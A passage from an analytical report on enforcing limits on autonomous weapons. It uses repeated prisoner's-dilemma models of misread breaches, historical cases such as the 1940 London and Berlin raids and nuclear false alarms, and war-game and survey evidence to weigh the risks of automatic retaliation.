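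A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If South acts only when two separate systems, each with the same error rates, both flag an attack, false alarms fall to about one every ten days, and 90% of the remaining alarms are true. However, South then misses nearly 10% of breaches instead of 5%. Independent checks are also hard to find. If a drone flies through heavy jamming because its pilot locked it onto a target beforehand, a radio monitor and a soldier watching from a trench may both conclude that it chose the target itself.

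### How one misreading becomes a feud

Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat and each misreads the other's move 1% of the time. The chance that at least one misreads in a given round is just under 2%, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average.

Suppose South wrongly believes that North has hunted infantry. South hunts infantry in the next round, and the two fall into the same cycle of alternating breaches that a real breach would have started.

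The cycle lasts until one side makes another mistake. If the side that is about to retaliate fails to notice the last breach, both return to restraint. If the side that is about to hold back sees a breach that did not happen, both hunt and get 1 each. A further misreading then puts them back into the alternating cycle.

In the long run four situations are equally common: both hold back, both hunt, only North hunts, and only South hunts. The average payoff is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that Per Molander showed this average holds at any error rate above zero. Making fewer errors delays the damage but does not change the long-run result.

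The feud can be worse if the two sides take turns instead of moving at the same moment. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, notes that a single error then leads two tit-for-tat players to breach on every later turn, because each copies the other's latest move. Armies are probably closer to this version, since they usually respond to what the enemy has just done.

How much the long run matters depends on how many rounds the war has. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, works out how much of a game of uncertain length two tit-for-tat players spend in each situation. Applied to a war with a one in ten chance of ending each month, and a 1% chance of misreading in each round, his method gives these results:

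| Length of a round | First misreading, on average | Share of rounds in which both sides hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A month | after about 4 years | 86% |
| A day | after 50 days | 35% |
| An hour | after 2 days | about 25% |
| A second | after 50 seconds | about 25% |

With monthly rounds, the war will probably end before either side makes an error, so tit-for-tat does little harm. With daily rounds, the two sides spend most of the war breaking a limit that neither wanted to break. Only software could play a round every second, and its first error would come in less than a minute.

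### Forgiving some breaches

The simplest fix is to let some breaches pass. Generous tit-for-tat always answers restraint with restraint but randomly forgives some breaches, which eventually breaks the cycle of retaliation.

If South forgives too many breaches, North will take advantage. When South forgives a share *g* of breaches, North's expected loss from a single breach falls from 3 to 3(1 − *g*), which offsets its gain of 2 only if *g* is at most 1/3. North might also cheat in every round, getting 5 when South forgives and 1 when it does not, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than steady restraint if *g* is at most 1/2. The stricter limit applies, so South can forgive at most one breach in three. At that rate, constant cheating earns North about 2.33 a round, well below the 3 it earns from restraint.

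The share of breaches to forgive depends on the payoffs. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs these games, gives the general formula. The share is the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for breaking the limit alone, *R* for mutual restraint, *P* for mutual breach, and *S* for holding back alone.

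The gain from forgiving is large. Two generous players who misread 1% of moves hold back about 98% of the time and average 2.98 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two ordinary tit-for-tat players.

South can forgive at most one violation in three when the next round counts as much as this one. If the next round counts 0.9 times as much, the limit drops to about one in four. If it counts only two-thirds as much, or if hunting alone is worth 6 instead of 5, South cannot forgive any.

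Missed breaches use up the same allowance as forgiven ones, because North benefits equally from both. If the next round counts for 0.9 as much as the current one, South has to answer at least 74% of breaches. If its sensors miss 5%, it can forgive about 22% of those it detects. If they miss more than 26%, it can forgive none, and a single round of retaliation no longer deters North. South would then need a longer or harsher response to each breach it detects, which would also make every false alarm more damaging. For a rule about whether a person or software chose the target, South could easily miss far more than a quarter of breaches.

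Forgiving strategies also do well in simulations. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated players who made occasional errors, and let strategies multiply or die out according to their scores. When Grim reran the simulation with 121 strategies, those that nearly always broke the rule did best at first. Tit-for-tat had driven them out by about the 250th generation, but then lost ground to versions of itself that forgave 10%, then 20%, then 30% of breaches.

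Grim then put the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, and the best strategy there forgave two-thirds of breaches. A government should not copy that strategy, because a constant cheater would average 3.67 points a round against it, more than it would get from mutual restraint. Such a strategy can do well among neighbours who have already eliminated the cheaters, but South faces one opponent and cannot count on that opponent being honest.

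### Accepting a response you caused

Forgiveness lets real breaches go unanswered. A strategy called contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by having the side that made a mistake accept retaliation without answering it. Suppose a fault in North's software leads a drone to kill a soldier on foot. South responds by hunting soldiers on foot in the next round. North knows that its own drone provoked this, so it does not retaliate, and both sides return to restraint. The accident leads to only one response, and a deliberate cheater is still punished every time.

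The legal ban on answering a lawful reprisal follows much the same logic.

Contrition fails when the two sides disagree about what happened. If South hunts because it misread a lawful attack, North knows it did nothing wrong, sees an unprovoked breach and answers it. South believes its response was justified, so it counts North's answer as a second breach. The feud then continues as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat, except that both governments sincerely believe they are in the right.

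In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments and simulations to compare generosity, contrition and Pavlov, a strategy that keeps its last move if the payoff was good and switches if it was bad. Pavlov was not robust. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored restraint quickly without exposing itself to exploitation.

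Pavlov has trouble partly because it keeps switching between restraint and hunting against an enemy that always hunts. The enemy gets 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3, so it loses nothing by cheating. Neill adds that two Pavlov players recover from an error in a few rounds if they move at the same time, but fall into a repeating six-move cycle if they take turns.

Wu and Axelrod studied only errors in carrying out a move, so their result is a better guide to a drone that hits the wrong target than to a dispute over who picked the target. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) has the same limitation. It proposes a fixed rule that corrects errors and resists repeated exploitation, but it assumes that players always know exactly what payoff they received. Armies often make mistakes in carrying out their own moves and in judging the other side's moves at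 the same time.

The tournaments date from about 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the original code for the second tournament's 63 entries running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. When they added a 1% chance that any move would be switched to its opposite, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, the ranking changed substantially, and several more complicated programs overtook tit-for-tat.

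One of these programs, by Otto Borufsen, mostly plays tit-for-tat but can get out of a run of mutual or alternating breaches. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the opponent has been cheating heavily or behaving at random, and if so it stops cooperating. The program that won under noise, however, cooperated slightly less than the average entrant, so its win does little to support generosity.

This is limited evidence. Knight and colleagues say that the entrants did not know errors would occur and might have written more forgiving programs if they had. A tournament also rewards programs for exploiting weak opponents. Two armies fighting each other for a whole war each have only one opponent, so how well a strategy does against 61 others is of little use to them.

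### Waiting for more evidence

Instead of forgiving at random, South could respond only after seeing two breaches in a row. This is tit-for-two-tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith entered in Axelrod's second tournament. If the chance of misreading is 1%, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 10,000. The first unjustified response then comes after about 5,000 rounds instead of 50. North would also let that single response pass, so no feud would start.

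The weakness is that North can hunt every other round without ever triggering a response. It would get 5 and 3 in alternate rounds, averaging 4, which is better than keeping the limit.

Counting alarms over a longer period makes that harder. South's detection system produces about 11 alarms on a day with one real breach. If South responded only to more than 20 alarms in a day, chance alone would push the count over 20 about once in ten months. If North's headquarters ordered 30 breaches a day, the count would pass 20 on the first day. But if North kept to five breaches a day, South would respond on only about one day in 25. The threshold in effect allows North a small number of breaches, which may be acceptable when 995 attacks out of 1,000 still respect the limit.

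Morrow, who advised governments to overlook minor breaches of the rules on prisoners, thought enemies also need a shared idea of which violations are big enough to deserve a response. If South keeps its threshold secret, North may cross it by accident and mistake South's response for an unprovoked attack. If South announces the threshold, though, North will know exactly which violations it can commit without a response. An announced threshold still seems safer, because a few tolerated breaches do less damage than a misunderstood reprisal.

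### When a faster answer makes things worse

Morrow borrowed an example from economics to explain why errors are hard to deal with. The members of a cartel agree to limit their production, but each sees only the market price. If the price falls, one of them may have cheated, or customers may simply be buying less. Cheating is profitable if the others never react, but if they react by producing more, a month of weak demand will sometimes lead them to wreck a cartel in which no one cheated.

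Suppose each alarm makes both sides hunt for a while before returning to restraint, which lowers each side's payoff by *C*. An alarm has probability *d* in a round when North cheats and *f* when it does not. To cancel the gain of 2 from cheating, *C*(*d* − *f*) has to be at least 2. But even if North never cheats, it loses an average of *fC* a round to false alarms. If *L* is the ratio *d*/*f*, the smallest *C* that cancels the gain from cheating makes this loss 2/(*L* − 1), so restraint is worth 3 − 2/(*L* − 1) a round.

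For the detection system above, *L* is 95 and restraint is worth about 2.98 a round, so the errors barely matter. If *L* is 3, restraint is worth 2. If *L* is 2, restraint is worth 1, the same as hunting all the time, so there is no point in having the limit.

If the threat works perfectly, North never cheats, so every alarm is false. South still has to respond to some of them, because a threat that it never carries out deters nobody. Few governments would knowingly start a round of killing over a breach that probably did not happen, and the law of reprisal forbids it. So a threat that seems sound in theory may be one that South would not, and should not, carry out.

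Deciding quickly weakens enforcement because evidence takes time to build up. Suppose South's sensors register an average of ten alarms a day when North holds back and 20 when North is hunting. If South decides every second whether to respond, almost every second passes without an alarm whatever North does. An alarm in any one second is only twice as likely if North is hunting, so *L* is 2 and the limit is worthless. Two alarms in the same second would be stronger evidence, but that happens far too rarely to deter anyone.

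Now suppose South waits until the end of the day and responds only if it has counted more than 20 alarms. The chance that it responds is about 0.16% if North has held back and 44% if North has hunted all day. Restraint is then worth about 2.8 a round, even when North has the option of cheating for only part of the day. South has the same sensors as before and has only waited longer to respond.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a repeated game: making the players more patient, letting them change their moves more often, and giving them information sooner. When each player can see exactly what the other does, the three changes are equivalent, and all of them help cooperation. When the players see only unreliable signals, patience still helps, but the other two changes can make cooperation harder. If players decide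 often, they have very little evidence for each decision. If information arrives in batches instead, a single response can deter cheating over the whole period, so honest players suffer fewer undeserved punishments.

This qualifies the earlier arithmetic, in which a quicker response always made South's threat stronger. That remains true when South is sure of a breach, but a quicker response can weaken the threat when South is still working out whether a breach occurred.

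Waiting for more evidence gains nothing if one piece is enough. South is much more likely to capture a drone that has no receiver and lists people among its permitted targets if North is cheating than if it is not, so South need not spend a week counting alarms. Waiting is also a poor choice for a side that expects to lose its positions within days, because the result in favor of waiting applies to players who care a good deal about the future. Better sensors always help, because the problem is acting sooner on the same evidence.

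The model also assumes that partners see only a shared result and cannot tell whose fault it was, so a response hurts everyone. South, by contrast, usually knows whose drone attacked. If it could respond in a way that hurt North a lot and itself very little, a false alarm would cause less needless harm. Sanctions may come close to that, but dropping a limit on drones does not, because South's own infantry suffers as soon as North drops the limit too.

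### London and Berlin, August 1940

On the night of 24 August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, probably while trying to hit the docks, according to HistoryNet. Göring had stated five days earlier that he alone could order raids on London. Furious, he demanded reports identifying the crews and promised to punish the captains and send them to infantry regiments, according to an account from the publisher Pen & Sword. Churchill knew only that London had been bombed, and wanted to "return the compliment" on Berlin.

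The next night the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent 70 bombers, which did little damage and killed no Germans. Hitler then ordered an all-out attack on London and other major cities, according to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*. Large raids on the London docks began on 7 September, and over the next nine months German bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain, 28,000 of them in London.

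In the popular version, told in The Past's *The Battle of Britain*, Britain and Germany had a tacit agreement to spare each other's civilians, Churchill mistook an accident for a deliberate attack, and everything else followed from his reprisal. This looks like the misreading in the tit-for-tat game, but the retaliation was more severe. In the game each side only copies the other's last move, while in 1940 Germany answered a raid that killed nobody by bombing London for months.

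A historian writing on OUPblog gives reasons to doubt that the accident mattered so much. The RAF had been bombing targets in or near German towns on every suitable night since 11 May, and bombs had been falling in and around London since mid-August. Germany had already ordered the raid of 7 September as the last stage of preparation for an invasion planned for the 15th. After weeks of nights in shelters, people in western Germany were demanding reprisals, so the government found it convenient to call the raid a reprisal.

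Göring's reasoning fits this account. On 3 September he told his commanders that the RAF was down to fewer than a hundred fighters and that the next target had to be London. Another HistoryNet article goes further and uses the diary of the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels to argue that Nazi leaders had planned the raid of 24 August well in advance. That is hard to reconcile with Göring's anger at the crews. It seems more likely that the raid was an accident and that Germany then began a campaign it had largely decided on for other reasons.

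Churchill's mistake was also more reasonable than the popular version suggests. If the two air forces really had been sparing each other's towns, an isolated raid on London would more likely have been an error than a change of policy. But by late August so many bombs had fallen on both countries that a deliberate attack was plausible. It would have been easier to treat a bomb as an accident in the spring.

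Neither side found it easy to stop. Once the bombing of Britain had clearly failed, German leaders worried that calling it off would cause a political reaction at home and encourage the British. They also wanted Stalin to keep believing that Britain was their main target while they prepared to invade the Soviet Union. These reasons had nothing to do with what Britain had done on 25 August, so the British government probably could not have spared London by waiting a week and investigating the first bombs.

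## When software detects the breach and answers it

In automatic retaliation, software triggers a response when it detects a breach, with no human decision in between. This could cut the delay before a reprisal to seconds. In August 1940, about a day passed between the bombs on central London and the British raid on Berlin. No government has announced that it will enforce limits on autonomous weapons this way, but armed forces already automate many of the steps.

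### What people do between a breach and a response

Suppose one of North's drones kills a soldier on foot, and South has set its software to answer any breach by sending drones after North's infantry. The software has to get through the steps that a human staff would otherwise take:

| Step | What the software does | What people have added |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Registers the drone, the explosion and any radio signal | Knowing that a sensor is faulty or that someone is running a test |
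| Classification | Labels the strike as one where no pilot chose the target | Noticing that the data make no sense |
| Attribution | Labels the drone as North's | Asking whether North's government ordered the strike |
| Choice of response | Looks up the answer its programmers wrote | Protesting, waiting or doing nothing |
| Launch | Releases South's drones | Refusing, or calling them back |
| The other side's reading | Nothing, since this happens in North | Explaining the launch, and believing an explanation |

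People did several of these jobs in the Second World War. The United States did not treat the smoke attacks on Guadalcanal as Japanese policy. After the explosion at Bari, the Allies said publicly that they would not use gas first, and Germany did not respond with gas. Software can do these jobs only if its designers anticipated them.

### What armed forces already automate

A ship's close-in gun can detect and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. It can skip the hardest steps in answering a breach, which are working out who fired and whether their government approved, because the ship has to stop the missile either way. The gun also destroys only the missile, so the enemy has little new to respond to.

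Larger missile defences usually leave the final decision to a person, but this does not always prevent mistakes. American operators of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq War. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the operators had the final say on firing but trusted the radar when it misidentified the aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

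Counter-battery fire reaches further into enemy territory. A radar tracks an incoming shell and calculates where it came from, often before it lands, and software can pass the position straight to the guns that will return fire. An officer normally checks for friendly troops and civilians near the target before ordering fire. Attribution is fairly easy because the shell's path leads back to the gun that fired it, although that gun may have moved by then.

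The hard part in cyberspace is identifying the attacker. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency secrets, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. He said it would block foreign cyberattacks automatically and could also strike back without human involvement. Attackers often work through computers in other countries, so he feared it would hit the wrong country. The claims about MonsterMind rest on his account.

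The Soviet Perimeter system automated retaliation for a nuclear attack, but with a delay. After registering nuclear explosions and losing contact with the high command, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, in case an order to halt came, before giving the officers in the bunker authority to launch. The officers would then fire rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the system ever went into service.

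The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which seems odd for a deterrent. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to calm the Soviet Union's own leaders. If retaliation was certain, nobody in Moscow had to launch in a hurry on an ambiguous warning. Automation can therefore slow a war down, at least when it replaces a decision that leaders would otherwise rush.

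### False alarms of nuclear attack

Early warning of nuclear attack provides the best public record of what happens when sensors and computers report a breach that would demand an answer. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counted 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 in which duty officers assessed a possible threat to North America. None was an attack. Four alarms led to a further conference with senior commanders, and none reached the level that includes the president. The system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so people had to sort through many harmless detections.

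One of the four alarms came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo written that day, Odom (1979) noted that the duty officer should technically have called the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered calling them but did not.

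On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. A minute before he planned to wake President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, and that the president's emergency aircraft took off without him. Because the simulation was realistic, common sense was little help, and officers needed the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

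A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines.

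Officers had reason to doubt the warning because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called the conference with senior commanders, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way. Three days later the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

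Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the error. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, because the officers kept following their checklists although their own sensor data showed no attack. Both conclusions fit the facts. People prevented anything irreversible, but by following procedures they took the alert further than their beliefs justified. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, also worried about the opposite error. He told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

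The Soviet Union had its own serious false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the error, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a large red screen and a reliability rating of "highest". Radar operators told him they saw nothing, and he reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

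*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that the false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. That could have happened if the AI had controlled the whole chain of command. If it had replaced only Petrov, it would have passed on a false report, but several command centres stood between him and a launch, and Soviet forces would probably have waited for actual explosions before firing.

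In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connected him to his commanders. Forden is fairly confident that Russian satellites showed no attack from the American missile fields.

A second, independent set of sensors helped to stop almost all of these alarms. In 1980 the United States responded to the fault by requiring more checking. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of attack. After the change, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

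South would have much less evidence than Petrov had for judging whether a suspected breach of a limit on autonomous weapons was real. A missile warning is shown to be false within about half an hour, when nothing explodes, but waiting an hour after a drone strike will not show whether a person or software chose the target. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, whereas a government testing a limit might well start with an attack as small as ten quadcopters.

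### How one false alarm multiplies

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the other side answers the response. Let *m* be the average number of further responses that each response provokes. A false alarm causes one response, which provokes an average of *m* more, which provoke *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the average total is 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, or 1/(1 − *m*). That is two responses when *m* is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and twenty when it is 0.95. When *m* reaches 1, the average total has no limit.

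In ordinary tit-for-tat, every response draws exactly one more, so *m* is 1 as long as nobody makes another mistake. If both sides forgive a third of breaches, *m* falls to 2/3 and a false alarm causes three acts on average.

Software can push *m* above 1 because one launch may trigger several systems. If South's drones cross three of North's sectors, and the software in each has a 40% chance of answering, *m* is 1.2. When *m* is above 1, some exchanges die out early and the rest grow until one side runs out of drones or switches off its software.

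An army could easily misjudge this danger. Suppose *m* is 1.1 and the number of answers to each response varies at random, following a Poisson distribution. About 82% of false alarms would then die out without anyone intervening. There would be a 38% chance of five in a row dying out, and the army might then conclude that its system was safe.

Responses can also get bigger. If each is 20% larger than the last, the twenty-first is about 38 times the size of the first. Reaching that size takes nearly three weeks at one response a day, and 20 seconds at one a second. Growth matters even when most exchanges are short. If each response has an 80% chance of drawing another that is 20% larger, the total force used averages 25 times that of the first response. If each is 25% larger, the average total is infinite, although the number of responses still averages five.

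Time affects *m*, although the formula leaves it out. With a day between responses, North's government can work out that South made a mistake, call South, or decide not to retaliate. If software answers within a second, the programmers have already set *m*. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert could have set off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Bomber crews starting their engines harmed nobody, which probably helped prevent escalation.

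Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine how such a loop might come about. Leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. The fleets retaliate excessively, and each counterattack crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop look weak at home, and nearly everyone dies. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence of how large *m* would be between real armies, but the political part is believable because leaders could make a trigger more sensitive in peacetime without immediate consequences.

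### The stock market crash of 2010

Many programs on stock exchanges already react to each other faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010 a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

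In the flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Defense One (2015) contrasted the crash with Petrov's decision and concluded that a human in the loop can act as a circuit breaker. The contrast is less clear than that. An automatic pause stopped the fall in E-Mini prices, so software can also halt a feedback loop if someone designs it to.

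Markets differ from war in several ways. An exchange can stop everyone's trading at once, but Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. An army that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, whereas a strike cannot be undone. Falling prices attract buyers, who push prices back up, but escalating drone strikes create no equivalent pressure towards peace.

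The crash is still a useful warning because it required no malfunction. Unlike the chip of 1980, which was broken, the fund's program did what its owner had asked. The trouble came from interactions between programs, which no firm could have found by testing its own program alone. South would have the same problem with automatic retaliation, because *m* depends partly on North's code.

### What the law makes of an automatic response

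A ship's gun that shoots down a missile is returning fire, which doesn't require a cabinet decision. South's software could also shoot down North's drone, or strike the van from which the drone's crew was still launching others. All of this is force used to stop an attacker, and it is lawful if it follows the ordinary rules, such as taking precautions to spare civilians. An automatic strike on a gun beside a clinic could easily break those rules.

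If the software instead sends drones after infantry 30 kilometres away, it is answering in kind. The infantry had nothing to do with the attack, and South is hurting them to change what North's government does. Even return fire at the van's crew, who were attacking, would break a ban on machines selecting people if South used drones that picked out the crew by themselves.

Under a treaty, South could answer in kind only if it met the conditions for a reprisal, including a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. South might argue that it met both in advance, because its cabinet approved the software and its foreign minister announced that South would respond in kind to any drone that hunted infantry. No court seems to have tested this argument, but it looks weak. The warning is supposed to give the enemy a chance to stop after a breach. A cabinet also cannot know in January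 whether a breach in June will be serious, whether protests will have failed, or how much force would be excessive.

The obstacle disappears if the limit was only a policy, because South's software could then lawfully drop it, provided each attack obeyed the laws of war. A treaty that lapsed towards any enemy that broke it first, as the 1925 gas protocol did for Britain and France, would probably also let the software drop the limit after a real breach. If it did so after a false alarm, South would be the one breaking the treaty. Legal restraint on automatic retaliation is therefore weakest for unilateral policies, the limits governments can adopt most easily while the Geneva talks remain blocked.

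### The case for automating retaliation

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it makes the threat credible. In the repeated game, South often does better to let a breach pass than to start a feud, and North can work this out and breach anyway. If software will retaliate regardless of what South's government wants at the time, North can't count on South letting the breach pass. Horowitz and colleagues describe this as a government tying its own hands, and think a weaker nuclear state might find it useful against a stronger enemy.

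They also explain why automating the response might not work. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A government that hands the decision to software cannot prove its commitment this way, because the enemy cannot see the code. South could claim to have automated its response without doing so, or secretly switch the system off. Even if North believed South, the threat would be just as firm after a false alarm as after a real breach.

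Speed is a good reason to automate defence, since a missile may leave a crew only seconds to react, but a poor reason to automate punishment. In a war with a one in ten chance of ending each month, a response that comes a week later deters about 98% as much as an immediate one. South can therefore spend that week examining the wreck while losing almost no deterrence. Perimeter's designers had a better case for automation because a first strike might have left no leaders to order a response, whereas South could still respond after a drone attack on a trench.

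Supporters can also say that software does not get angry or lose its nerve. Germany kept prisoners shackled for almost a year after Britain had released its own, mostly because of Hitler. A program could end reprisals on the day the enemy complied, as the law requires. It could also leave some breaches unanswered at random, which a cabinet would struggle to justify to soldiers' families. But people would choose its settings, perhaps in anger. Human hesitation was also useful in 1979 and 1983, when American duty officers and then Petrov held back alarms that their procedures required them to pass on.

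Most of these advantages come from fixing the response in advance, which South can do without letting software start it. South could publish the scale and duration of its response to each type of breach and leave its ministers to decide only whether a breach had happened. They might still lose their nerve, so the threat would be less certain than an automatic one. But they could also question conflicting warnings, such as one command post showing 200 missiles while another showed none.

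## What war games and experiments show about escalation

Researchers have no battles from which to estimate how often one automatic response would provoke another, so they have put officers, politicians, members of the public and language models into invented crises and recorded their choices. Nearly all of this work concerns crises in general rather than cases where one side may have broken a rule.

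### Faster weapons and empty cockpits

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, drew partly on a war game. Yuna Wong, its lead author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems.

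The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This matters more for limits on autonomy, because an army that signals resolve by loosening human control is doing what a limit would forbid. The enemy may also miss the signal, since it usually cannot see what level of autonomy a drone is set to.

RAND ran one game, did not compare it with a slower version, and called the report exploratory. The result makes it plausible that speed leads to escalation, but does not show how likely this is. The players also had no agreed limits on autonomous weapons to keep or break.

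In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, compared responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft with responses to the loss of a drone. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Three teams learned that the aircraft's four crew members had died, and the other four learned that it was a Predator drone.

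All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games is a small sample, but if aircraft type had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones whose crews had died is 1 in 35.

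Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real governments have behaved the same way. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

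These results apply only partly to limits on autonomous weapons. If North's drones kill South's infantry, South is in the same position as the teams whose crew died. The calming effect would apply if South responded by destroying only North's drones, because North would then have lost only machines. But the same effect would also weaken the threat. In a further war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect no retaliation, and RAND similarly concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

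Machines worsened the crisis in one set of games and calmed it in the other, but the two sets changed different things. Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to discuss a drone that people had been flying, while RAND's players had weapons that acted at machine speed. A war in which machines mostly destroy machines could stay fairly calm as long as people choose the responses. In the feedback model, fewer deaths should lower the number of responses that each response provokes, and speed should raise it. No one has varied both in the same game, so it is not known which effect is larger.

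### Do people believe an automatic threat?

The main argument for automatic retaliation is that an enemy will believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Every respondent read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat President Putin would give the order, and in the other a computer would launch automatically.

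Compared with the threat that Putin controlled, the automatic one had these effects:

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Perceived chance of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12 points higher | lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
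| 117 British members of Parliament, 2024 | no significant difference | lower | no significant difference |

The first survey had the strongest wording. It said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the second and third did not. The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Alternatively, an unprecedented threat may have given them a better excuse to back down.

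The first survey supports automatic retaliation less than its emphasis on credibility implies. A threat gives an enemy a reason to keep a rule only if punishment is much more likely after a breach than without one. In this survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by 13 points if it did not, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. More respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automatic (20%, compared with 11% when it was not), but they may have been reacting to a more frightening situation rather than to a clearer incentive.

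All the respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automatic version, that the system was switched on. A real enemy would lack this information, so the experiment leaves out the problem that one side cannot see the other's code. The published version of the research (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, in *Delegating Destruction*) describes the evidence for automatic threats as "somewhat inconsistent".

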